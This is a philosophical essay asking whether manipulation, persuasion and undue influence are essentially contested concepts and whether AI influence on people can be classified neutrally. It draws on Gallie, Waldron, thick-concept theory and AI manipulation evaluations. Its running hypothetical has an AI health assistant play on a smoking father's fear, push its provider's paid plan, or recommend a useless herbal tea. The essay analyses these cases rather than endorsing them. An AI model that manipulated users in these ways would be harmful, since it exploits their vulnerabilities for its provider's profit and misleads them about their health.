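# Are manipulation, persuasion and undue influence essentially contested concepts, and can AI influence be classified neutrally?

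## What it means to call a concept essentially contested

An essentially contested concept is one whose core meaning people dispute, with respectable reasons on every side and no prospect of a final answer. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), whose examples include art, democracy and social justice. The idea bears on artificial intelligence because developers, regulators and researchers now classify AI systems' influence on people as persuasion, manipulation or undue influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, notes that several developers mention manipulation, or something close to it, in the documents they publish with new models. If these three concepts are essentially contested, anyone who reports that a model manipulates its users has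 taken a side in a dispute about values. If they are not, someone may be able to write a standard that people with different values could all apply.

### The smoker and his daughter

A man who smokes mentions his small daughter to an AI health assistant. The assistant truthfully tells him that she may grow up without him if he keeps smoking. It then suggests that he pick a date to quit.

Two variants keep the sentence about the daughter word for word and change what comes after it. In the paid-plan version, the assistant then sells the man a quitting programme run by the company that provides the assistant. In the useless-remedy version, it recommends a herbal tea that does nothing for smokers and earns the company no money.

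The plain version can be read as persuasion or as manipulation. It looks like ordinary persuasion because it is true, relevant and in the man's interest. But he surely knew already that smoking kills, so the assistant told him nothing new, and it picked the fact most likely to frighten a father. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has support for both readings. It lists making someone feel guilty and heightening a fear to change someone's mind among the tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation. It also notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when the viewer learns nothing from them.

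The paid plan introduces a profit motive. Some people will think this completely changes how to judge the recommendation, while others will think a good plan is good regardless of who profits. The tea recommendation offers false hope. Most people would call it deceptive if the assistant had information that the tea was useless. Otherwise, it looks more like a mistake.

Undue influence is a legal and ethical term for influence so improper or excessive that the resulting decision should not count as freely made. Whether it applies here depends on both the message and the man's relationship with the assistant. Suppose he relies on the assistant as he would on a doctor, and signs up for the plan at two in the morning in a panic. Someone could think the message was fair and still doubt that he chose the plan freely.

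Two people could agree on every fact in this story and still label the messages differently. What sort of disagreement would that be?

### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie begins by contrasting two disputes about a picture. In the first, someone calls it an oil painting and may be wrong because the painter used tempera, but both sides agree on what the words mean and what would settle the matter. The second is about whether the picture is a work of art, and here people can accept all the same facts about it and still disagree, because they differ over what makes anything a work of art. Gallie says that disputes of the second kind are "not resolvable by argument of any kind", but that people still sustain them with perfectly good arguments and evidence.

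Not every long quarrel qualifies. The paper sets seven conditions, and democracy illustrates them well:

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that people use it to credit something with value. To call a policy democratic is, most of the time, to praise it.
2. The valued thing is internally complex, though people value it as a whole. Democracy takes in the power to vote a government out, equal access to office, and active participation by citizens.
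3. People can rank those parts differently without talking nonsense. One puts elections first, another participation.
4. The concept is open. Changing circumstances alter what counts as a democratic achievement, and nobody can say in advance how.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All parties trace their use to an exemplar, an original whose authority they accept. Many very different political movements claim the French Revolution.
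7. The rivalry itself plausibly keeps the original achievement alive, or develops it, as well as circumstances allow. Gallie is hesitant about democracy here, since the rivalry might simply inflame conflict between nations.

The last two conditions answer the objection that the disputants may be using one word for two concepts, and would have nothing to argue about once someone had separated them. Gallie responds with an invented sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and each team's supporters call it the champions because they think it plays the game best. To a critic who says that the teams are playing different games, Gallie replies that they are playing the same game if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of an earlier team that they all still admire. If a concept's users share no such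 model, the concept may be "radically confused", and they would do better to split it up.

Arguing can still be worthwhile. A supporter who is already wavering may see one superb performance by the speed bowlers and change sides, and may be right to do so given what they already valued in the game. Others will recognize that the same performance counts in the bowlers' favor but won't change sides. Gallie takes this to show that such changes of mind can be more or less rational, even though no general principle will ever settle the dispute.

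Manipulation fits some of the conditions on Gallie's list better than others. It is certainly complex, because the truth of the message, the openness of its purpose, the pressure on the listener and the interests it serves all seem to matter, and people rank them differently. But Gallie wrote about valued achievements, and manipulation is usually a fault. Political and legal theorists have still applied the label to concepts of bad things, including "coercion" and "genocide", as Väyrynen notes in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* (2014). The condition of a shared exemplar is harder to extend to manipulation. Iago, who works Othello into a murderous jealousy in Shakespeare's play, is a very clear example of a manipulator, but people who disagree about manipulation are not competing to continue his work. One possible repair is to treat manipulation as a failure to live up to some contested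 ideal, such as respect for another person's judgement, and to look for an exemplar of that ideal instead.

### Disputes at the core and doubts at the edge

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took up the idea in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* The disputed American presidential election of 2000, in which nearly everyone involved appealed to the rule of law, prompted the article. Waldron searched a legal database and found law reviews calling dozens of things essentially contested, including bankruptcy, motherhood and prosperity. Often the writers meant only that people argued about these things a great deal. On Waldron's reading, "essentially" in Gallie's phrase instead means that the dispute is about the core of the concept and not just its borderline.

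In a borderline dispute about colour, people agree that some things are blue and others green, but hesitate over the shades between. With democracy, they disagree even about the case that was supposed to fix the word's meaning. Some people treat the United States as the model case, so that if it is not a democracy, nothing is. Others consider it a poor example because of its low turnout, its powerful courts or its treatment of the worst-off. Waldron adds that disagreement over central cases is not enough to make a concept essentially contested. The concept must also be evaluative and complex in the way Gallie described.

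The smoker example illustrates both sorts of dispute. Suppose the assistant repeats its sentence about the daughter. Saying it once is encouragement and saying it fifty times a week is nagging, but nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other. The boundary is vague, and a rule such as "no more than twice a week" would settle it, though somewhat arbitrarily. Now suppose the assistant sends the message only once, and one person holds it up as a model of honest persuasion while another holds it up as a model of manipulation because it appeals directly to a father's fear. A limit on repetition would not settle their disagreement.

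Ambiguity is another problem: one word has two meanings, and the parties talk past each other until somebody notices. A dispute can also rest on a plain error. A critic who calls the message manipulative because they believe smoking is harmless has the facts wrong, and a doctor can correct them. Bowker, in *When I say … essentially contested concept* (2026), prescribes precision for vagueness and analysis for confusion. Bowker holds that neither works on an essentially contested concept, because a single official definition impoverishes it without making it clearer.

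Essentially contested concepts are not entirely separate from ambiguous and vague ones. Gallie concedes in a footnote that they are also ambiguous at the outset and persistently vague. A sharper definition may therefore remove a good deal of disagreement about manipulation and still leave some that it cannot resolve. Waldron warns against using the label as a "cop-out" and points out that some statements about democracy are simply false, for instance that it is a living animal. Anyone who calls a concept essentially contested should explain what people gain by continuing to argue over it.

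Waldron uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a concept and a conception to explain how people who mean different things by a word can still be arguing about the same thing. The concept is the subject they share, and a conception is one party's detailed account of it. Two people can share the concept of democracy while one offers a conception based on elections and the other one based on economic equality. Similarly, people can share a rough concept of manipulation but hold rival conceptions of it, some stressing hidden influence, others trickery or pressure.

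A laboratory that wants to test for manipulation has to choose a conception of it, and there is more than one standard for choosing. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) distinguishes a narrow criterion, on which a good conception captures all and only the cases of manipulation, from a broader one that also considers whether the conception can guide design. The two criteria can favour different conceptions. For example, a conception that raters find easy to apply may miss much of what worries people about the smoker. A high score on a test that uses such a conception is good evidence about manipulation as the test defines it, but weaker evidence about manipulation in general.

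### Words that describe and judge at once

A term is evaluative if it expresses approval or disapproval by some standard, moral or not. Philosophers call concepts such as "good" and "wrong" thin because they evaluate a thing but describe very little about it. A thick concept, a name the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in 1985, both evaluates and describes. "Selfish" is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Calling an act selfish criticises it and also says that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's.

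"Manipulative" looks thick. It usually criticises, and it also describes how the influence worked, so people don't call a burglar manipulative merely for breaking a window. Philosophers dispute whether the criticism can be separated from the description. R. M. Hare thought it could, because a person who rejects the values behind a word like "lewd" could still use it purely descriptively, perhaps with a certain tone of voice or in scare quotes. If he is right, it should be possible in principle to remove the disapproval from "manipulative" and keep a neutral description that covers the same cases.

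John McDowell argued the opposite, and *Thick Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates his argument with the word "chaste". An outsider might have no grasp, even in imagination, of the sexual morality behind the word. If its descriptive part alone fixed what it applies to, the outsider could learn that part and then predict which new cases insiders would call chaste. McDowell thinks the outsider could not. Applied to manipulation, the argument suggests that a checklist without evaluative terms would work well on the cases its makers had in mind but misclassify new ones. The argument depends heavily on a guess about what an outsider could learn. A language model that predicted people's verdicts in new cases would not obviously refute it, since such a model has trained on a great deal of text written by insiders.

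A narrower distinction, between moralised and non-moralised definitions, matters more for drafting. A moralised definition makes moral wrongness, at least in some respect, part of the word's meaning. The philosopher Allen Wood's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "murder" defined as wrongful homicide. If manipulation likewise means wrongful influence other than coercion, nobody can decide whether the assistant manipulated the smoker without first deciding whether it wronged him. Wood prefers non-moralised definitions, which use no moral terms, so that people can establish the facts before arguing about whether those facts are a reason to condemn the act.

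A non-moralised definition need not be value-free, however. "Influence that makes a person more afraid than the situation warrants" contains no moral term, but applying it requires a standard for how much fear is fitting, and people may disagree about how frightened a father who smokes ought to be. A company can truthfully say that its definition of manipulation contains no moral language, but its raters will still have to make value judgements to use it.

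### Persuasion and manipulation at their simplest

Some disputes over these labels are only verbal, and many of them arise from the word "persuasion". Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) reports that psychologists use it descriptively, as a synonym for influence, while philosophers stress reasons and argument. Galley's philosophy dissertation, *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), uses the word as philosophers do, to mean giving reasons in order to change someone's mind. So a psychologist may call all three messages to the smoker persuasion while a philosopher withholds the word from at least one, and they may disagree only about vocabulary.

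Manipulation is influence that involves neither force nor the honest giving of reasons, but not all such influence is manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview fits that description, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. People disagree about what else manipulation requires. AI researchers tend to say that it must undermine reasoning in some way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly, and treats it as overlapping with persuasion.

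El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion as the umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to distinguish in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The two are even harder to separate in the smoker's case, because a single sentence gives him a relevant fact and plays on his fear.

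### Three senses of "neutral"

People who ask for a neutral test of manipulation may want different things. A value-free test contains no evaluative terms. An aim-neutral test gives the same result whichever side the message favours. A judge-neutral test gives the same result whoever applies it. A test can have one of these properties and lack the others.

Suppose raters test for manipulation by checking only whether a message mentions the listener's possible death. This test is value-free, aim-neutral and highly judge-neutral, but it is useless because it also flags every cancer doctor who honestly tells a patient they may die. Neutrality alone is easy to achieve, but it is hard to combine with verdicts that track what people mean by manipulation.

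Or suppose the raters check whether the assistant's provider makes money if the man does what the message suggests. This test also uses no evaluative term, and any two accountants should agree on the result. But it flags the message about the paid plan and not the other two, so the result depends on whose interest the message serves. The test is therefore value-free and judge-neutral but not aim-neutral.

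Suppose the raters now judge whether the sentence about the daughter stirs up more fear than the facts about smoking warrant. The sentence and the facts are the same in all three versions, so the verdict should be the same too. As worded, the test is therefore aim-neutral, though not value-free. Whether it is judge-neutral depends on the raters, since one who lost a parent to lung cancer may think no amount of fear excessive. A rater who wants people to quit may also judge the plain message more leniently than the sales pitch, and then the test is not aim-neutral in use.

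The opposite is true of a test of whether the man would be worse off for following the advice. "Worse off" is evaluative, and the test is designed to distinguish the message about the tea from the one about the date for quitting. Yet doctors who disagree about most other things might almost all reach the same verdict on these messages.

Akbulut and colleagues draw a related distinction between process harm and outcome harm. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it works against a person's ability to deliberate. It does outcome harm only when it changes a belief or an action and the change is bad for the person. They estimate process harm by counting manipulative cues, which are named tactics such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. If the sentence about the daughter is the only cue, the count is the same for all three messages. Only the tea message would do outcome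 harm as they define it. But they measure how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift, not whether the shift is bad for them, so a man who quits smoking counts the same as a man who buys the tea.

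## The view that calling an AI manipulative is a moral judgement

Raters can agree on how many guilt appeals and false deadlines a message contains and still disagree about whether it was manipulative. One explanation is that the word "manipulative" expresses condemnation. On this view, a person who calls an AI system manipulative has made a moral judgement, whether or not they meant to, and a colleague who rejects the label may judge the same conduct less harshly.

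### From a disputed word to a moral judgement

The argument for the view has five steps:

1. To call an influence manipulative is to condemn it.
2. What people condemn under that name has several parts. The influence may be hidden, bypass the person's reasoning, exploit a weakness, serve the influencer's own ends, or do harm.
3. None of these parts is present in every case of manipulation, and none is enough by itself, so anyone who uses the word has to weigh them against one another.
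4. People weigh them by their values. Someone who prizes independence of mind will care most about whether the influence bypassed reasoning, and someone who prizes wellbeing will care most about harm.
5. People can therefore agree on every fact about a message, and about the model that produced it, and still disagree about the label. More evidence about the text or the model will not settle the dispute.

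People can disagree about which of the three messages to the smoker to condemn, without needing to see more of the transcript, because they object to different things. Someone who objects mainly to self-serving aims will condemn the message promoting the paid plan and accept the other two. Someone who objects mainly to harm will condemn the one recommending herbal tea, because a man who trusts it will keep smoking. Anyone who thinks manipulation is essentially the exploitation of weakness has to consider condemning all three, since each works on a father's fear. But someone who objects mainly to hidden influence may well accept the plain message, because any father who reads it can see what it is meant to make him do.

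Real cases can be similar. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, begins with an experiment that Facebook's data scientists ran in 2012. For a week they altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, to test whether this changed the emotions users expressed online. Those facts are clear enough, but whether the company manipulated its users depends on how one judges them. The influence was hidden and worked on people's moods, but its immediate aim was research rather than sales.

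There is decent evidence that people use the word "manipulative" to condemn. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, observes that people typically understand manipulation in a highly moralised way, because they regard manipulativeness as a bad character trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more telling example. It lists making someone feel guilty about a plan as a manipulative tactic, but adds that this may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. The tactic is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as manipulative may depend on the morality of the plan. However, Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the counterexample of a person who rebukes a neighbour for a genuine wrong and still "rubs it in" manipulatively.

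It is harder to show that this weighing depends on people's values. People may disagree because their experience differs, for instance if only one of them has used a dozen chatbots that turned out to be selling something. Gallie still gives a reason to look to values. When people merely describe a complicated set of facts, several descriptions will usually serve, and it would be absurd to insist on one without an evidential or methodological reason. But people who are praising or blaming have a motive to insist on one description, because it may help their case more than another. Gallie suspects, but does not claim to show, that no purely descriptive concept is complex, variously describable and open to change in the way contested concepts are. Väyrynen rejects the inference that a concept is evaluative because it is contested.

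The conclusion also applies only to labels that people dispute, and hardly anyone would dispute some of them. If the assistant invents a tearful message from the smoker's daughter, a transcript and a phone call to the daughter will convince almost everybody that it manipulated the smoker. Even in a disputed case, evidence may rightly sway Gallie's waverers. Studies of raters could measure how often people actually disagree about the label.

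### Why definitions keep failing

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) lists some acts that all seem manipulative, though it is not obvious what they have in common. Satan tempts the fasting Christ with bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. In a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until they had him lecturing from the hallway.

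The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature unites cases of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Ackerman holds that the word has "combinatorial vagueness". It is associated with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, inhibiting rational deliberation and being unethical, but none of these is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. This account only partly supports the moral-judgement view. An act's being unethical counts towards calling it manipulative, but since no feature is necessary, an act could also be manipulative without being unethical.

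Cohen gives counterexamples to each of the leading definitions. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, the definition is too broad, because it includes smiling at a clerk to get better service and giving a colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder. Cohen uses a case from Gorin to argue that manipulation doesn't have to subvert reason either. James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James manipulated Jacques even though Jacques's reasoning worked as it should at every point.

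Noggle's own definition is more promising. It treats manipulation as an attempt to lead people astray by giving them false beliefs, inappropriate emotions or other faulty states of mind. Cohen objects with the case of a beggar who waits until a family has gone into an expensive chocolate shop and only then asks the father for help, in front of his children. The father gives because of values he really holds, so the beggar has manipulated him without leading him astray. The health assistant is uncomfortably similar, since it also moves a father with a true and well-chosen reminder of his child. In Cohen's converse case, a man in a foul mood tells a passer-by that he doesn't know whether the street leads to the market, when he does. He has planted a false belief, but Cohen thinks he hasn't manipulated anyone.

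Cohen argues more generally that even if philosophers fixed each definition, people could not apply it without already knowing a good deal about manipulation. In one example, David truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, but he really wants her friend to come along. His motive hardly matters if Dina had asked him for advice, but the same advice looks manipulative if he sought her out knowing that she is interested in him. Nothing in the definition Cohen is testing indicates that it matters who started the conversation, so people have to know this already and have a sense of what is normal in the situation.

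This makes AI influence awkward to classify. People know from long experience what a doctor, a salesman or a friend may properly say to them. A company's AI health assistant is a little like all three, and its users may not agree on which norms apply.

However, Cohen wants a purely descriptive concept and does not conclude that the label is a moral judgement. A later chapter of the same book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with a set of criteria none of which is necessary. The criteria include getting into the target's head, exploiting vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. Applying them takes judgement, but so does telling whether a joke fell flat, which is not a moral question. The failure of definitions is good evidence that no simple checklist will work, but rather weak evidence that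 the label is moral.

### Gallie's conditions and the three concepts

Gallie's framework would explain why a dispute over a condemning word might never end, so it matters how well manipulation, persuasion and undue influence fit it. The fit need not be perfect. *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept*, a paper in legal philosophy, points out that theorists routinely drop one or more of the seven conditions and still use the label. It treats the conditions as guidelines, but says that if a concept fails most of them, that is a reason to withhold the label. In the table, "persuasion" means influence by reasons, as it does in philosophy, except where the entry mentions psychologists.

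| Gallie's condition | Manipulation | Persuasion | Undue influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a valued achievement | No, it names a fault | Yes, mildly; not in the psychologists' sense | No, it names a fault |
| Internally complex | Yes | Yes: truth, relevance, openness, freedom to disagree | Yes: pressure, trust, the person's state, the outcome |
| Parts allow rival rankings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
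| Open to unforeseen change | Yes | Yes | Yes, as new relationships of trust appear |
| Users know that others contest their use | Often | Sometimes; many disputes are only about vocabulary | Yes, when two sides argue a case |
| Shared exemplar | Doubtful; perhaps Iago | Perhaps Socrates | No obvious one |
| Rivalry develops the exemplar's achievement | Hardly, since nobody wants more of it | Plausible | Doubtful, though argument may sharpen the standard |

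Manipulation is not an achievement, as Gallie's first condition requires, but the political theorist Michael Freeden holds that essentially contested concepts can also stand for things people disapprove of. The political scientist John Gerring makes a similar point by asking how anyone could define slavery or genocide without using a pejorative term. Broadening the first condition in this way is reasonable, but it does less to support the requirement that rivals share an exemplar. That requirement made sense because the rivals Gallie described were all trying to do the same thing well.

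Iago is the best candidate for an exemplar of manipulation. Rival theorists compete to explain him, though not to imitate him. Those who think manipulators hide their intentions can point out that Othello takes him for a friend, and those who think manipulation is trickery can point to the false beliefs and baseless suspicions he plants. He also exploits a weakness and does terrible harm, so he fits almost every theory. Gallie's teams had much the same relation to the side they all admired.

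But agreement about Iago is also a problem for the view. Waldron requires a dispute about the core of a concept, and if everyone accepts the central case, the disagreement may only be about borderline cases. Cohen quotes the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who had never met anyone who couldn't readily give an example of manipulation. The best answer is probably that people agree that Iago is a manipulator but disagree about what makes him one, and that their different explanations lead to different verdicts on the health assistant. This answer fits Gallie's account better than Waldron's.

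Psychologists use "persuasion" for any influence through communication. That sense hardly praises or blames, so it fails Gallie's condition that an essentially contested concept be evaluative. Philosophers use the word for bringing someone round by good reasons, and this sense fits Gallie's conditions better than manipulation does. Persuading someone in this way is an achievement, and the ideal goes back at least to Plato's contrast between dialectic and rhetoric. Its limits are also open to dispute. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen maintains that rational persuasion and non-argumentative influence are often two aspects of the same thing. A teacher who explains a proof with obvious delight is doing both. People can therefore disagree about how much warmth or good timing an honest argument may contain, and the dispute over manipulation may be largely this older dispute, framed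 in terms of what honest persuasion excludes.

"Undue" is plainly evaluative, since it means more than is proper. But undue influence fits badly with Gallie's picture of a contest without judges, because a dispute over it may go before a court, which has to find for one side. The ruling settles the case for the parties, though people can go on arguing about what the law ought to count as undue.

Another test is whether a dispute would survive a clear statement of the criteria. *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept* gives the example of whether the CN Tower in Toronto is a building. People may disagree, but they are not very attached to their criteria for buildings, so an explicit definition would probably end most such arguments. A company would object more strongly if a regulator's definition classified its most popular assistant as manipulative. But its attachment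 to a different definition might be commercial rather than moral, and that would not show that the concept is essentially contested.

### Can manipulation be right?

The simplest version of this view defines manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion. Few philosophers accept this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who tricks a would-be murderer into going to the wrong house seems to have manipulated him and to have done the right thing. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb before it explodes.

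A defender of the moralised definition can reply that an act may be wrong in one respect and right overall. If it would have been better for the interrogator to learn the location just as quickly by honest means, then the manipulation did have something wrong with it, which the lives at stake outweighed. The reply is even more natural in a domestic case from the same entry. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. One can be glad the friend did it and still wish there had been an honest way.

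Games are harder to explain this way, because a footballer who sends the goalkeeper the wrong way hasn't done something slightly wrong that the goal makes up for. The philosopher Marcia Baron therefore defends a mixed view, on which manipulation is presumed wrong but the presumption can be defeated, and where it isn't, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. The defender might instead deny that a feint is manipulation. But then they are using the moral verdict to decide what counts as manipulation, so nobody can use the definition to reach the verdict.

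Baron also keeps morality in the concept, but without defining all manipulation as wrong. On this account, manipulativeness is a vice of excess in how far, how, when, whom and to what ends one tries to influence other people. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak up, for instance by letting a friend drive home drunk. A health assistant that never mentioned the man's smoking would be at fault in the same way. "Manipulative" is then a thick concept, because nobody could apply it without some view of how much influence is right. But excess alone does not distinguish manipulation from other behaviour, as the encyclopedia points out. Coercion is also excessive, and so is continuing to offer perfectly rational arguments after the other person has made it clear that they are unwelcome.

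Cohen is the furthest from this view. *An Elusive Concept* describes an ordinary morning on which a parent sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast, tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is a grown-up, and texts a colleague a slightly dramatic account of why they are late. Cohen counts all of this as manipulation and thinks that manipulation is not even typically bad, and that people believe otherwise because they have extreme cases in mind. If Cohen is right, condemnation is not part of the word's meaning, though people may still usually use the word to condemn. A colleague who found out about the text and called it manipulative would certainly be complaining. This habit makes a public accusation of manipulation against an AI company a moral one in practice, but it does not show that every use of the word has to be a moral judgement.

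### Whom the label blames when a machine does the influencing

Condemnation normally has a target, but with AI the target can be hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people buy more or stay longer. It could easily settle on tactics that no human chose, but that anyone would call manipulation if a human had chosen them.

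Some philosophers deny that manipulation requires an intention, so "this model is manipulative" can describe how the model affects people without implying that anyone is to blame. Others say that only beings with intentions can manipulate in the full sense, and that machines do so only loosely or exert "manipulation-like" influence. One can also trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The label is then an accusation of negligence, and how much care is enough is plainly a question of values. So the view that the label is a moral judgement is much more convincing when the speaker is blaming a company than when an engineer is describing what a model does.

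### Do such concepts exist at all?

In the dissertation *Gallie's Thesis and Its Aftermath*, Pennanen (2021) doubts that anyone has convincingly shown that essentially contested concepts exist. Pennanen mainly criticises the idea that a dispute never ends because a single concept has a special structure. The dissertation divides Gallie's seven conditions into those about meaning and those about use, and argues that the ones about use are key. On this account, a concept is essentially contestable when people use it to persuade one another within a disagreement that is reasonable on both sides.

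On this account, the moral-judgement view is partly right, but whether it applies depends on who is speaking. A campaigner who calls a chatbot manipulative is trying to win people over, and others may reasonably resist. A paid rater who ticks "manipulative" on a form that defines the term is not trying to persuade anyone and may be making no moral judgement. The difficulty comes when a laboratory adds up the ticks and announces that its model is not manipulative, because the public will understand the word in the campaigner's sense.

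Gallie worried about what people would do once they accepted that nobody could win the argument. As long as each side believes that its own use of a term is the only one an honest and informed person could approve, it has a reason to keep persuading. Without that belief, he feared, some might decide "to cut the cackle, to damn the heretics" and stop arguing. Similarly, a company that considers every definition of manipulation contestable could pick one under which its own model is not manipulative, and a government could impose one under which a disfavoured company's model is.

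He answers that people who will reason only if they can expect a final victory were never very reasonable, and that a decision to stop arguing does not follow logically from learning that an argument has no end. He also expects people to argue better if they see their rivals as a lasting source of useful criticism. The logical point is fair, but a regulator has to care about what companies are likely to do, whether or not logic justifies it.

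Some people can't wait for the argument to improve. Gallie concedes that people often have to take a side when they would rather stay uncommitted. For example, a laboratory that must decide this week whether to release a health assistant has to decide whether the sentence about the daughter counts as manipulation.

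## The view that manipulation can be defined without moral terms

Allen Wood's advice to establish the facts before arguing about ethics would suit an AI laboratory that has to meet a release date. If the laboratory defined manipulation without moral terms, colleagues with very different values could perhaps apply the definition together.

The political scientist Felix Oppenheim defended this programme for the vocabulary of politics, most fully in *Political Concepts* (1981). He wanted definitions of words such as "power" and "freedom" that a conservative and a socialist could both use to describe the same society. Roughly, on his account, one person exercises power over another by influencing the other's choices, or by preventing or punishing the other's actions. The conservative and the socialist can then find out whether a curfew keeps people indoors before they argue about whether it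 should. Oppenheim was rebuilding the concepts for research, so he did not expect his definitions to match ordinary speech everywhere.

The political theorist William Connolly argued in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974) that definitions without moral terms leave out why people use the words, which is to group acts that matter to them in a similar way. Someone who says that a person has power over others is usually holding that person responsible for limiting what the others can do, and a definition that omits this gives little guidance about new cases. While McDowell doubted that an outsider could predict what insiders would call chaste, Connolly made the more practical objection that nobody has a reason to draw a word's boundary in one place rather than another without the concern behind the word.

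Oppenheim could accept part of this, because a concern can explain why people want a category without deciding what belongs to it. Toxicologists study arsenic because it kills people, but they can measure how much of it is in a glass of water without disapproving of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about manipulation. A definition that links manipulation to deception, for instance, may help to explain why the word expresses condemnation without making wrongness part of its meaning. Connolly's objection therefore succeeds only if people must return to their moral concerns to sort the cases, and that depends on the definition.

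### Four definitions and the cases that trouble them

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This definition fits online advertising well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenage users felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements. If an advertiser did use it to show a girl a diet product when she felt insecure, she would see the advertisement but not know why it had appeared at that moment.

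Open manipulation is the obvious difficulty. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from Gorin in which Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of the reason. Wilson relapses and loses the promotion. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of many such people, but Adams never tries to hide the strategy.

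Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. On that definition, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, and a government could reduce manipulation by training buyers instead of restraining salesmen. This objection is weaker, because Susser and colleagues treat the attempt to be covert as central, so they could still say that the salesman was manipulative but failed.

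Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as trying to lead people astray, which means moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. The definition does not require secrecy. A belief falls short of the ideal if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Gaslighting fits this definition well, because the victim comes to distrust a judgement that is in fact sound. Nagging fits badly, because a parent who gives in to a teenager's demands for a new phone need not have any false belief or misplaced feeling.

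Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) is meant to cover such pressure as well. It treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and it counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. A parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea makes this kind of mistake. But another parent, nagged in the same way, might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and so make no mistake.

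Theorists of this kind also disagree about whose ideals count. In a case that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Mike does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He tells her repeatedly over a weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Mike believes that she ought to feel extremely guilty. He is not a manipulator if manipulators must regard the feeling they induce as inappropriate, but he is one if the standard is objective and that much guilt is in fact inappropriate.

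In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage" their ability to think the choice over, and more manipulative the further it falls short. One of his cases is a health campaign that truthfully warns people that their chance of dying of heart disease will triple unless they change some habit, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The campaign uses the figure that alarms people instead of the one that would help them think. Sunstein is willing to call this manipulative, but adds that it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

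Sunstein's definition is hard to apply to responses that nobody has a duty to deliberate about, such as an immediate liking for a food. Suppose a man puts his friend off oysters by showing her something disgusting whenever she orders them. He seems to have manipulated her, yet she had no duty to deliberate about oysters. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that such cases complicate the definition, and credits Barnhill with raising them. Barnhill (2016) returned to them in a commentary on the article.

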